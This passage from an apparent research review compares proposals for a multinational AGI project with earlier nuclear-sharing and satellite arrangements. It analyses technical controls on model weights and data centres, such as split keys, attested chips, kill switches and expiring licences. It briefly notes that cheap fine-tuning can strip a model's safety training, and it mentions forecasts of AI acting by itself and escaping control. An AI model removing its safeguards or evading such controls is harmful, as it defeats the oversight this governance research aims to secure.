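- strong evidence that stationed nuclear weapons reduce a country's motives for building its own;
- only very limited evidence that alliances do;
- no evidence that stationed troops do.

Reiter argues that a threatened country has less need for its own bomb if it expects help in a war. It may still refuse foreign nuclear weapons, because they could draw it into a war it wants to avoid.

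Bleek and Lorber's *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (2013) is more optimistic about promises. It combines statistics with a study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s, and concludes that guarantees significantly reduce an ally's tendency to seek nuclear weapons.

Measurement may account for part of this disagreement. Sukin points out in *How Credible Nuclear Security Guarantees Backfire* that earlier studies used formal defence pacts as a proxy for nuclear guarantees. The usual data leave out the 1953 treaty between the United States and South Korea, one of the most prominent American nuclear guarantees. Some studies also count pacts with Latin American countries from 1945 that would not have involved nuclear protection.

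South Korea also fits Reiter's findings poorly. It started a secret nuclear weapons programme after President Nixon decided in 1970 to withdraw some American troops, although American nuclear weapons stayed in the country. West Germany was already hosting American nuclear weapons when it joined France and Italy in a short-lived nuclear weapons project in the late 1950s, after American newspapers reported plans for large troop cuts. One widely used list of national nuclear weapons programmes omits West Germany and Italy, so a study that relied on it could wrongly count both as cases where stationed weapons prevented a programme.

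*To help allies, send security guarantees, not nuclear bombs* (Fuhrmann and Sechser, 2014) examines whether hosting another country's nuclear weapons protects a country from attack. It identifies 23 publicly known foreign deployments between 1945 and 2000. Hosting made no measurable difference to the risk of attack, but having a nuclear-armed ally reduced it considerably.

This is compatible with Reiter's result, because a bomb on an ally's soil might reassure the ally without making any difference to its enemy. Denis Healey, whom Sukin quotes, thought that American retaliation needed only 5% credibility to deter the Russians, but 95% to reassure the Europeans.

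In a companion paper, *Nuclear Strategy, Nonproliferation, and the Causes of Foreign Nuclear Deployments* (2014), Fuhrmann and Sechser found that governments stationed weapons abroad mainly to protect allies and project military power, and that preventing proliferation played little role. This makes it less likely that the United States chose its hosts because they were about to build bombs, a choice that would have distorted Reiter's comparison. But the allies it most wanted to protect often received troops, firm promises and diplomatic pressure as well as nuclear weapons, so the effects of each are hard to separate.

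A guarantee can also frighten the people it is supposed to reassure. In spring 2021 Sukin asked 1,233 people in Britain to imagine a Russian attack on a NATO country. She randomly varied whether Russia used nuclear weapons, whether the possible American response was nuclear, and whether British military officials thought that response likely.

| What people read about the American response | Support for investing in British nuclear weapons |
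|---|---|
| Nuclear response likely | 36% |
| Nuclear response unlikely | 33% |
| Conventional response likely | 30% |

Support was highest among people who expected a nuclear response, but it should have been lowest if a credible nuclear guarantee replaced the need for national weapons. The differences are small, though, and the main effect reached the usual 5% level of statistical significance only after Sukin adjusted for people's backgrounds and views on foreign policy. Britain already has its own bombs, so the experiment is weak evidence about countries deciding whether to build their first.

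Sorg found in a dissertation that foreign military deployments made citizens of host countries feel less need for defence, but did not necessarily make them feel better protected.

Guarantees may help even after a country has started a weapons programme. *The Right Tool* (Petrovics, 2021) compares ways of getting countries to give up such programmes, using data on weapons-seeking states from 1945 to 2012. Lasting peacetime commitments worked best, while coercion often risked making the country try harder to get weapons.

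The evidence that guarantees discourage allies from building bombs is fairly good, though there are important exceptions. The evidence that the guarantor must also station bombs in the ally's country is thinner and comes largely from Reiter's study.

### Few cases, mostly survivors

Eight arrangements are too few to separate six explanations. NATO sharing had a dominant partner, a common enemy, idle weapons, slow technical change and a vague procedure, so its survival cannot show which of these mattered most.

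The sample is also biased towards arrangements that governments found acceptable. The Multilateral Force and the international agency proposed in 1946 might have been very unstable, but neither operated.

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States dropped two in 1945, so no dual-key or NATO consultation procedure has ever had to work in a nuclear war.

Even the absence of seizures is weaker evidence of stability than it looks. If NATO allies have hosted American nuclear weapons for about 400 country-years (one for each host in each year), and the risk of a seizure was 0.75% in each of them, there was still about a 5% chance of no seizure in that whole period. At the same rate, five hosts would have about an 85% chance of at least one seizure in the next fifty years. The true risk is probably much lower, because hosts have strong reasons not to take a bomb, but the record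 alone cannot establish that.

Some of the record was also luck. The Nike-Hercules missile that launched by accident could have been nuclear-armed, and bases that nobody inspected may have had other lapses.

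## Proposals to run an AGI project on these models

Most writers who propose a joint AGI project want the United States and its allies to build AGI together, so that no single government controls it. They disagree about how much say the allies should have, whether anyone else may build AGI at the same time, and whether governments should own the project.

### Intelsat for AGI

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, is the most detailed plan. It builds on the 2025 Forethought report in which he and Rose Hadshar recommended Intelsat as a model without claiming that a joint project was a good idea. MacAskill now tentatively thinks it is, though he calls the plan work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong.

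Nine countries would found the project. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany supply essential parts of the chip industry. The project would hire one or more existing companies to develop AGI, and would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. Members would need the project's approval to train any model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, about fifty times as many as GPT-4 took.

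Other countries that accept this limit and do not attack members would be "in good standing". They would get cheap access to the models, a share of the profits and a promise that nobody would use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty. The members would cut everyone else off from AI-related trade.

MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to improve the chance that China will join later. Taiwan would therefore have no founder's vote, even though it makes most of the world's advanced chips and perhaps has the most bargaining power of any supplier.

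Like Intelsat, the project would have a small founding group, votes based on investment, private contractors and a temporary first treaty. The members would agree on permanent terms within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. But any individual or large company could buy shares, whereas governments chose Intelsat's investors. The plan also depends on a ban on rival projects, and Intelsat could not impose such a ban on the Soviet Union.

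### Who could outvote whom

The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. The project would reserve 10% for countries in good standing and sell the remaining 23% in stages. Votes would follow equity, but only countries could vote.

The United States could win any ordinary vote alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. These decisions include which company to hire, what values to build into the AI, when to release a model and whether to amend the treaty.

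MacAskill does not specify whether the reserved shares would vote, and nobody can know how many of the shares on sale countries would buy. These two questions determine how many votes the United States would need from others:

| Equity that votes | Total points | American share of the votes | Points needed from others for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' shares only | 67 | 77.6% | None |
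| Founders' and reserved shares | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| Founders' shares and all those on sale | 90 | 57.8% | 8 |
| All shares | 100 | 52% | About 14.7 |

The United States alone would have two-thirds of the votes unless more than 78 points of equity carried votes. If companies bought nearly all the shares on sale, only the rule about founders would stop the United States from making major decisions alone. MacAskill's main text includes that rule, but his draft treaty requires only two-thirds of the votes, so the United States might be able to amend the treaty without anyone else's agreement.

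If every share votes and the eight smaller founders hold equal stakes, the United States and five of them would satisfy the rule about founders but have only 61.4 points, 5.3 short of the 66.7 required. All nine founders together would have 67 points, so the rest of the world could not stop them. Nobody could pass anything over American opposition, because the others would have at most 48 points. Any four founders could block a major decision under the main text, whatever their shares.

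Intelsat's early 12.5-point margin was a better limit on the United States, its largest member, which always needed partners for a major decision, however few other members voted. MacAskill's plan would protect the allies more reliably if it used the same kind of margin, or at least if the draft treaty kept the rule about founders. He would also give every founder a kill switch for the data centres and split the encrypted model weights among the founders, so the allies would not depend on votes alone.

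### An allied partnership

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership of the United States, allied democracies and leading Western companies that would give the allies less formal power. His main model is the F-35 fighter's development programme, which partner countries joined in three tiers. Those that paid more got more technology, better access to contracts and earlier deliveries.

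Belfield takes from CERN the idea of pooling money for equipment that few countries could afford alone. He would not copy CERN's openness to rivals, because AI has far more military uses than particle physics, and he calls a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable. He also rejects CERN's equal votes. He thinks unanimity, one vote per country and votes weighted by funding could each produce deadlock or leave the United States outvoted. He therefore expects the American government to decide after notifying or consulting its partners, much as it has offered to do with NATO on nuclear weapons.

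The allies' real influence would come from their ability to withdraw. The United States needs Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese factories, and could use Canadian electricity. Belfield suggests that the allies could threaten to build a project of their own, but he doubts that Japan, South Korea or Taiwan would risk losing American military protection by doing so.

He would begin with a pilot. The partners would order the next generation of chips in advance, train one advanced model and invest more if it went well. Later they might absorb the remaining private and national projects. Belfield would put the computers in the United States under American security, while MacAskill would put half of them in other founding countries. Splitting training between sites can slow it down. In one experiment Belfield cites, a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train that way. MacAskill accepts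 some inefficiency because he wants to make it harder for the United States to seize the project.

Belfield ranks private, national and allied AGI projects on seven criteria. The allied project comes first on five: legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding an adversarial race and resistance to misuse. It comes second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are his judgements, and they don't show how large the differences are. The allied project's last place on feasibility could outweigh its five first places, because it would have no benefits if it never started.

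### CERN for AI

Europeans have used the phrase "CERN for AI" since at least 2021, when Jörg Bienert of the German AI Association called for one in an interview, according to The Decoder's *Europe's €200 billion AI bet signals a new era*. The Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* argues that making advanced AI reliable is an unsolved scientific problem, and that Europe should not leave it to foreign companies.

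The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* offers a more detailed design. It gives ultimate control to the member countries, which would at first be European states and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Two boards of independent experts would advise on the project's mission and on how to expand and release its work. The plan copies CERN's shared facilities and government control, but it is less open than CERN because members would join in tiers to protect sensitive technology.

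The European Commission has used the CERN comparison for a more modest proposal, AI "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. In its action plan, quoted by AIwire (2025), the Commission traces them to "the ambition that underlies CERN". According to The Decoder, companies and governments would run the first four as partnerships open to all firms. The Commission also set up RAISE, which EUbusiness describes as a "virtual European institute" that coordinates computing power, data, researchers and funding.

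In February 2026 the European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) announced a competition to fund one project to train an advanced European model. *Comissão Europeia lança Frontier AI Grand Challenge*, from the Portuguese research funder FCT, gives the prize as up to 2.5% of the capacity of Europe's shared supercomputers for a year. It says this is comparable to the resources behind the world's most advanced models, which seems unlikely for such a small share of a public network. The Commission was also recruiting experts until 12 March for a forum on advanced AI, according to MLex's *EU forum on frontier AI needs experts* (2026).

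None of these European steps gave several governments joint control of an AGI project. The computer scientists Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens want a single research centre with long-term public funding, and CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026) reports their concern that others are diluting the idea. An article in Science|Business accuses the Commission of playing with words and calls on a coalition of willing states to build the centre instead. The criticism is fair, because companies that rent computers in the same building do not share control of what they make, and shared control was the main reason for comparing the project with CERN.

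### One permitted project

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes that one international body develop advanced AI and that its members ban everyone else from doing so. The body would be highly secure and share the benefits among the countries that signed. Companies could still build narrower AI systems. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) combines the consortium with a worldwide limit on computing power.

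An essay in TIME presents MAGIC as a possible "CERN for AI", and an extract in *We can prevent AI disaster like we prevented nuclear* compares the two on the grounds that both take work out of private hands. The comparison is strained, because CERN has never had the sole right to build particle colliders and did not take them over from private companies. MAGIC shares CERN's international organisation, but not its freedom to publish or its tolerance of competitors. It more closely resembles the uranium monopoly that the Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed in 1946.

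Some people who support a limit on computing power oppose exempting MAGIC from it. They argue that if nobody knows how to build AGI safely, an international laboratory could lose control of it just as a company could. This objection is strong if the consortium plans to go ahead anyway, but weaker if it uses its monopoly to wait, since it would have no competitor to beat.

### Open global investment

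*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes leaving AGI development to one or more companies and letting people, funds and governments around the world buy shares in them. The host government, probably the United States, would regulate the companies and promise not to nationalise them. A company might limit any one foreign country to 20% of its shares and give some shares more votes than others. The company and the host government would each have something like a veto over the other's plans.

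Bostrom thinks that treaties for an AGI version of CERN or Intelsat would be slower and harder to arrange than buying shares under existing law. He expects that such bodies would also need much public money, and that a staff drawn from many countries would make spying easier. His model keeps Intelsat's return on investment and its link between investment and voting power, but drops the treaty and government ownership. He concedes that other countries might find an AGI version of Intelsat more legitimate, and that it could spare their profits from American tax. He is not very confident in this view, and offers the model mainly for comparison with the others.

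The argument about speed is strong against a treaty among nearly 200 countries but weaker against a small group. Intelsat's founders, for example, signed their first agreements two years after Congress passed the satellite law, though even two years could be too long if AGI is close.

Bostrom also argues that his model would be fairer than an American government project. He uses the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). If only Americans owned a national project, all in equal shares, the worldwide figure would be about 0.96. He puts the figure for existing share ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. The difference is small, and people without savings would own nothing under either system. Critics object that founders and early investors would become enormously rich from companies that had put everyone in danger. Bostrom replies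 that governments could tax very large gains, as long as the taxes did not amount to confiscation.

### The case for and against

Whether a joint project would spread power depends on the alternative. MacAskill expects it to constrain the United States more than a purely American government project would, because every partner would fear being left powerless and demand safeguards. But it would put more power in one place than leaving AGI to several regulated companies would, which he lists among his main doubts.

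A joint project could also reduce racing. If its members led by a wide margin, they could pause for a few months at a dangerous point without losing their lead. The larger training runs in MacAskill's proposal would bring AGI sooner, but he would accept that in return for more control over when to stop. Belfield adds that a rival would have less reason to fear a surprise attack, since Washington would struggle to persuade allies and companies to support one in secret.

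China might see the same alliance as a larger threat. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites the argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the Soviet Union rejected the American plan of 1946 because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. They conclude that rivals will think it unfair to lock in one country's lead. China could raise the same objection to a project with a permanent American majority. MacAskill would offer China membership and a share of the benefits, which is a real inducement, but no way to outvote the United States.

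The main practical objections are delay and leaks. MacAskill concedes that more bureaucracy could cause the project to fall behind or to make bad decisions that lead to a disaster. Letting the United States decide ordinary questions alone would reduce delay but weaken the other members' control.

Belfield acknowledges the risk of leaks, citing Klaus Fuchs, a British citizen who spied for the Soviet Union inside the Manhattan Project. But he argues that the United States already shares very sensitive intelligence with close allies, and that the project could vet its staff just as strictly. He adds that in 2024 no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research institute. A government project might therefore be more secure than a company, even with foreign staff. However, researchers would have to accept intrusive background checks and work in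 sealed, windowless rooms, and many might refuse.

Nine governments could decide for everyone more legitimately than one government or company, but MacAskill himself calls his founding group unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world. He still prefers the group to a project led by the United Nations because the Security Council could deadlock. *Towards a Global Agency for Governing Artificial General Intelligence* proposes a broader body backed by the UN, governments, companies and the engineering association IEEE. It lists ten challenges for this proposal, including too much centralised power.

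### Are nuclear analogies any use?

Many writers think nuclear history is a poor guide to AI. A bomb has one purpose, while AI has uses throughout the economy. AI also changes quickly, private companies lead its development, and software is easier to copy and hide than uranium. Governments disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas Hiroshima showed them what an atomic bomb could do.

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and she argues that the comparison can be useful despite these differences. It gives people precise terms for discussing deterrence and arms races. It can also help them avoid policies that failed, or that worked only because of something peculiar to nuclear technology. Ambitious proposals for AI are also easier to discuss when people remember that governments once seriously considered giving control of the bomb to an international agency.

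She is right that a comparison can teach something even when the two cases differ. But she selected works that already drew lessons from nuclear history, so her review shows how people use the analogy, not how often it misleads them. Making a radical proposal easier to discuss also doesn't make it more likely to work.

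## Technical locks on model weights and data centres

MacAskill would put one lock on the model weights and another on the data centres. The lock on the weights is more like the coded lock on a bomb, but a bomb is used only once, so it needs only one unlocking. A model may answer questions for years, and partners who agreed to switch it on may later change their minds.

### Splitting a key

The key to encrypted weights is a secret number. Engineers can divide it among several holders by secret sharing, a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979.

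Suppose the key is 7, and any two of three governments should be able to recover it. All the arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. A computer picks a random number, here 3, and draws the line f(x) = 7 + 3x. Each government receives one point on the line:

- The first gets f(1) = 10.
- The second gets f(2) = 13, which leaves 2.
- The third gets f(3) = 16, which leaves 5.

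Two points determine a line. From the first point to the second, the value changes by 2 − 10 = −8, which equals 3 modulo 11, so the slope is 3. Going back one step from the first point gives 10 − 3 = 7, the key. The other two pairs of governments get the same key.

The first government on its own knows only that the key plus the slope leaves 10. If the key were 0, the slope would be 10; if the key were 1, the slope would be 9, and so on. All eleven possible keys are equally likely because the computer chose the slope at random, so one share reveals nothing about the key. Anyone could guess a number below 11, so a real system would use numbers with dozens of digits. To require k holders instead of two, it would replace the line with a curve that takes k points to determine.

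### Six of nine

MacAskill's proposal for Forethought would let any six of the nine founders (two-thirds) decrypt the weights, "if technically feasible". Any four could block this by withholding their shares of the key. The United States would have one share, the same as New Zealand, and no veto, because any six of the other eight founders could decrypt the weights without it.

This conflicts with his voting rules, which would let the United States block any major decision. If six allies wanted to open a model and the United States refused, the allies would lose the vote but could still decrypt the weights and run them in the half of the data centres outside the United States.

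A different design would remove the conflict. The project could require two keys, give one to the United States, and split the other among the remaining eight founders so that any five of them could recover it. Opening the weights would still take six founders, but one would have to be the United States. Washington would probably insist on something like this.

The founders would also have to watch how the key was made. If a single computer created it, whoever controlled that computer could keep a complete copy.

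### Splitting the model

A shared key protects the weights only while they are encrypted, and ordinary chips need them in readable form. Once six founders had decrypted the weights, the country hosting the computers could copy them or keep running them without the key, even after the others withdrew their consent.

One safeguard is to give the host only part of the model. A neural network processes text through a series of layers, each passing its results to the next. *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic et al., 2018) proposed giving different layers to different parties, so that every use of the model would need every party's consent. It also tested how hard it would be to rebuild a missing part using the rest of the model, and found that the difficulty depended more on the part's type and position than on its size. Retraining a missing part might be too expensive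 for a small group of thieves, but probably not for a government that hosts half the project's data centres.

Splitting the model by layers also works badly with a six-of-nine rule. At least four founders must hold each piece so that any six have the complete model. To ensure that any five are missing a piece, every possible group of four must hold one that nobody else has, which requires 126 pieces. Five founders working together would then have 125 of them and might rebuild the last one fairly cheaply. If the founders split a key instead, five of them could learn nothing about it from their shares.

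A thief could also collect the pieces one at a time. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes this harder by changing the pieces regularly. Suppose one piece multiplies a number by 2 and the next multiplies it by 3, so together they multiply it by 6. The holders could change the first to 10 and the second to 3/5, and the two would still multiply it by 6. But a thief who combined the old first piece with the new second piece would multiply it by 6/5. The system does this with large random matrices instead of single numbers.

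They tested it on models with about half a billion and one billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights). A change every 30 seconds made the models 3% slower and used 10% more memory on the chips. Turning mismatched pieces into a working model took at least 60% as much training text as training a new one from scratch. This falls short of the standard in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024), that extracting a model should take more computing than training a new one.

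The low overhead is encouraging, but the design assumes that an attacker controls only a small share of the machines. In MacAskill's plan, the United States would host half of them and might hold every piece at once. The project could prevent this by limiting each country to one section of the model. Each token (a word or part of a word) would then have to pass through several countries. With nine sections and a tenth of a second per transfer, each token would take almost a second.

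### Computing on hidden numbers

In secure multi-party computation, the parties run the model by calculating with their shares of the weights, which they never put together. Suppose the three governments also share the number 2, using the line 2 + 5x modulo 11, which gives them shares of 7, 1 and 6. Each government adds its two shares modulo 11, and the totals are 6, 3 and 0. These totals lie on the line 9 + 8x, so any two governments can recover 9, the sum of 7 and 2, without revealing either number.

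The governments can add hidden numbers without communicating, but they have to exchange messages to multiply two of them. A large language model performs billions of multiplications for every token.

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted answer. In principle, a host could run an encrypted model, and the founders could share the key needed to read each answer. But most published systems are designed instead to hide a customer's question from the company that runs the model. In *Cerium* (2025), for example, the weights are on the company's server and only the question is encrypted. Encrypting the weights too would require more computation.

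That overhead is already very high. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 120 studies of security in AI services and found that most tests of cryptographic methods stop at models about the size of BERT, a language model from 2018. The table adds three newer measurements, from *FuseFSS* (2026), *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) and *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026). The last two papers used Nvidia's H100 chip.

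| Source | Method | Parameters | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, on a system called PUMA | Multi-party, three parties | 7 billion | About 5 minutes per token |
| *FuseFSS* | Multi-party, two servers | About 0.34 billion | 3 seconds to process 128 tokens |
| You and colleagues | Homomorphic | 8 billion | 94.5 seconds to read 128 tokens, or 25.3 with eight chips |
| Kanpak and Unat | Homomorphic | About 0.12 billion | 544 seconds per token written |

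At 544 seconds per token, a 500-token answer would take more than three days, and the model producing it was small even by 2019 standards. Some openly published models now have about a trillion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the largest model in the table.

Homomorphic encryption is improving quickly. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) took about 366 seconds for a task that You and colleagues completed in 94.5 seconds with the same model and type of chip, though the two may have used different encryption settings. Even another tenfold improvement would leave homomorphic encryption far too slow for an AGI project to use its model heavily.

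Adding partners makes multi-party computation even slower. In one test in *Federated Inference* (2026), a very small network took about 0.5 seconds with two parties and about 1.8 seconds with four, not counting delays between sites. PUMA also assumes that every party follows the procedure and at worst tries to learn more than it should. A government that wanted to seize the project might not follow the procedure.

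### Hardware that proves what it runs

Some chips have a protected area whose contents the computer's operator is not supposed to be able to read. They can also prove what they are running, which is called attestation. A project could combine this with a shared key:

1. The chip loads an approved program and the encrypted weights.
2. It calculates a digital fingerprint of both and signs it with a secret number from its manufacturer.
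3. Each founder checks the signature and the fingerprint, then sends its share of the key to the protected area.
4. When six shares have arrived, the chip decrypts the weights there and runs only the approved program.

This takes much less computing time than cryptography alone. On Nvidia chips of the H100 generation, Zhou and colleagues report a slowdown of less than 7% for most questions to a language model, and close to zero for larger models and longer texts. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the fingerprint took about a minute for models of seven to nine billion parameters, and the hardware's proofs added about 0.1% to the running time. If the time grows in proportion to size, fingerprinting a model with a trillion parameters would take about two hours, but the project would need to do it only once for each version.

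The founders would have to trust the hardware instead of the host. Zhou and colleagues warn that protected areas have a long record of leaking information, and that customers need the operator's cooperation to switch the protection on or check it. A treaty could require that cooperation. A harder problem is that Nvidia is an American company, so the allies would be relying on its signature to restrain the American government.

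*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI models in use. The technology for fifteen is already in commercial service, but Ansari judged none of them adequate when a highly capable state runs the machines. The ratings are largely one person's judgement, although a second rater agreed exactly on five of the seven he checked. The conclusion is still plausible, because such a state has the chips in its own buildings and can spend years studying them.

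Protected hardware also can't secure a readable copy of the model outside it. In *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) therefore put a lock in the model itself. They remove a small set of especially important weights and keep those as the key. Without these weights, an image model choosing among 100 categories was right 1.02% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. The lock still works after the model is updated, unlike earlier locks of this kind. They tested it only on small models, and it protects a leaked copy only if the key weights were missing when it leaked.

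### Kill switches and expiring licences

The founders' kill switches are meant to guard against the United States taking over the data centres after the project has built AGI. MacAskill does not say whether one founder could use a switch alone. If one could, every founder would have a veto over running the model, although it would take four to stop anyone decrypting it. Accidents would also be more likely. If each founder had a 1% chance of using the switch wrongly, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 8.6%.

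A kill switch works only if the command reaches the machines, and the host controls the buildings, the power and the communications around them. The allies would also have to notice the takeover in time.

An expiring licence avoids part of this problem, because the chips stop unless they receive new permission. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends that an American government project explore controls built into AI chips, but does not choose a design. In one possible version, each chip would need a new licence every thirty days, signed by six of the nine founders. Any four founders could then shut the data centres down within a month by refusing to sign. The host could not prevent this by cutting off outside contact, because no new licence could arrive.

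Once the founders have agreed to decrypt the weights, the host needs no further consent from them, whereas a licence has to be renewed. Renewals give the allies continuing influence, and shorter licences give them more. Under a 30-day licence, a host that broke the agreement the day after a renewal would still have 29 days left, which could be a long time if the AI was improving quickly.

Shorter licences would leave less time for misuse but cause more accidental shutdowns. Suppose each founder has an independent 5% chance of failing to sign at each renewal. The chance of at least one shutdown in a year is then about 0.8% with monthly renewals and about 21% with daily renewals. The project could allow a few days' grace, but a dishonest host could use those days to misuse the model. If hospitals and power grids depended on the model, the founders might be too afraid of the damage to let a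 licence lapse.

Licences restrict only chips built to check for them. Older chips would keep working without a licence, as would any chips a country made for itself without the check.

### Copies from before the lock

The table shows how far each lock would protect against someone stealing the weights, the host using them without permission, and outsiders running a copy elsewhere.

| Lock | Theft | Use by the host | Use by outsiders | What it leaves open |
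|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared key | Makes an encrypted copy useless | Blocked until the founders open the weights | Blocked if their copy is encrypted | Anything after opening |
| Split model | Thief needs every piece | Needs the other holders each time | Need every piece | Rebuilding a missing piece |
| Multi-party computation | Thief needs enough shares | Needs the other parties each time | Need enough shares | Parties that work together; very slow |
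| Homomorphic encryption of the weights | Makes a copy useless without the key | Host cannot read the answers alone | Need the key | Misuse by the keyholders; slower still |
| Attested hardware | Protects weights inside the chip | Limits the host to approved programs | No effect on a readable copy | Flaws in the chip; trust in its maker |
| Kill switch | No protection | Stops it if the command arrives | No effect elsewhere | The weights survive |
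| Expiring licence | No protection | Stops it when the licence runs out | Stops only licensed chips | Older or unlicensed chips |

None of these locks can retrieve a readable copy of a model's weights that someone made earlier. The weights are readable during training, and engineers normally save many versions along the way. A project that encrypted only the finished model would have to trust everyone who had handled the earlier versions. The companies it hired would also already have advanced models of their own.

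Long and colleagues' method could help here, because it keeps the model in pieces from the start of training. It made training only 1.6% slower, but they have not shown that it works for models near the size an AGI project would train. Before training began, the founders would also have to agree on who would hold each piece.

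## What does not carry over to AGI

A nuclear bomb is a physical object that a government owns, keeps in a known place and hopes never to use. Little of this is true of an AI model, so an AGI project would lack much of what probably kept the earlier arrangements stable. Some doubts about such a project are based on what AI systems already do, and others on forecasts.

| Question | Earlier arrangements | AGI project | Basis for the doubt |
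|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone copy the asset? | No | Yes | Evidence |
| Must it run to be useful? | Satellites yes, bombs no | Yes, constantly | Evidence |
| How long does a lock protect it? | Decades for a bomb | Perhaps months | Evidence, while anyone may train large models |
| Can a treaty keep up with it? | Usually | Doubtful | Recent trends, which may not last |
| Will the leader pull further ahead? | Intelsat's members expected not | Possibly | Mostly forecasts |
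| Can it act by itself? | No | To some extent | Evidence of breaches; forecasts of losing control |
| Who owns it? | Mostly governments | Companies | Evidence |

### Copies

When American custodians took the nuclear bombs off Greek and Turkish aircraft in 1974, neither air force had any left. Nobody could recover a stolen model this way. Kimi K3, a very large Chinese model that anyone can download, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. It would fit on a portable disk or transfer over a gigabit connection in about three and a half hours. The owner would still have a copy and might not notice the theft.

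The safeguards developers train into a model also offer little protection once someone else has the weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which further training on as few as ten examples, costing less than $0.20, weakened a model's safety training. The UK's AI Security Institute calls the release of weights "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

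But a copy of the weights is useless without computers to run it. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, lists 64 or more AI chips in its setup for the model Kimi K3 and says most people who hold such a model cannot run it. Governments could therefore try to control the chips. Hatz describes Baker's argument that if governments focused on chips, checking an AI treaty might be no harder than checking nuclear treaties has been. She also notes that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive.

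Smuggling has already weakened controls on chips. Gomes describes a network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At a guessed price of $30,000 each, that would be more than 5,000 chips, enough for about eighty setups of 64. Chip controls would probably stop most criminals from running a stolen model, but not a determined government.

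### Constant use

A nuclear bomb can deter an attack while it sits in a vault, so a host country that would refuse to fly the mission does its partners no harm on an ordinary day. An AI model is useful only while it runs. If it answered a million questions a day and the partners had to approve each one, they would be approving about twelve every second. They also could not leave it unclear for decades who decides, as NATO did, because the project would need an answer on its first day.

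Using a veto would be expensive too. If the project earned $100 billion a year, a month's pause would cost it about $8 billion, and companies in every member country would lose a service they relied on. A government that thought the model was dangerous would face strong pressure to let it keep running, including from its own voters.

The partners could instead consent in stages. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a board with legal authority to approve new training runs and any wider permissions for the AI. The project would have to stop at formal checkpoints until its staff had made a positive case that continuing was safe. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want something similar for the whole industry, with AI companies agreeing on limits to how capable their systems become and safeguards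 required before each increase.

Nine governments could probably handle a few such decisions a year. Intelsat's members voted on satellites and launches, not telephone calls. But if the partners vote only on these larger decisions, whoever operates the model controls its daily use. The partners might approve a model as a research assistant, and the host might then use it to plan military operations. The host has much less room to do this with a bomb, because the partners approve one particular use.

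A mistaken veto is also less clearly the safer error. It is safer if the main danger is the model itself, but if a hostile rival is two months behind, a veto that lasts three months could give that rival the lead.

### How long a lock protects

A coded lock on a bomb can remain useful for decades because very few other people can get a bomb, but a lock on an AI model is worth less if everyone can soon download an equally capable one. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, reported in May that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months.

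Other measures give similar results. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long before each major open model's release a public closed model first reached the same score. The gap was 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro in November and 175 days for Amazon's Ergo in December. Open models are further behind at hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability.

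The true gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private tests, and suggests that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make it nearly eight months instead of four. Raschka adds that companies may reach a given score with private models well before they release anything.

The lag also reflects a world where anyone with enough chips is allowed to train a large model. If MacAskill's ban on large training runs outside the project held, open models could not follow so closely, and a lock on the project's model would protect its lead for longer. A short lag is therefore partly a reason for the ban. But the best open models come from Chinese companies, and the ban would bind China only if it joined or wanted the benefits of good standing. A lock on the project's weights might protect its lead for years if China cooperated,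 but only for months if it didn't.

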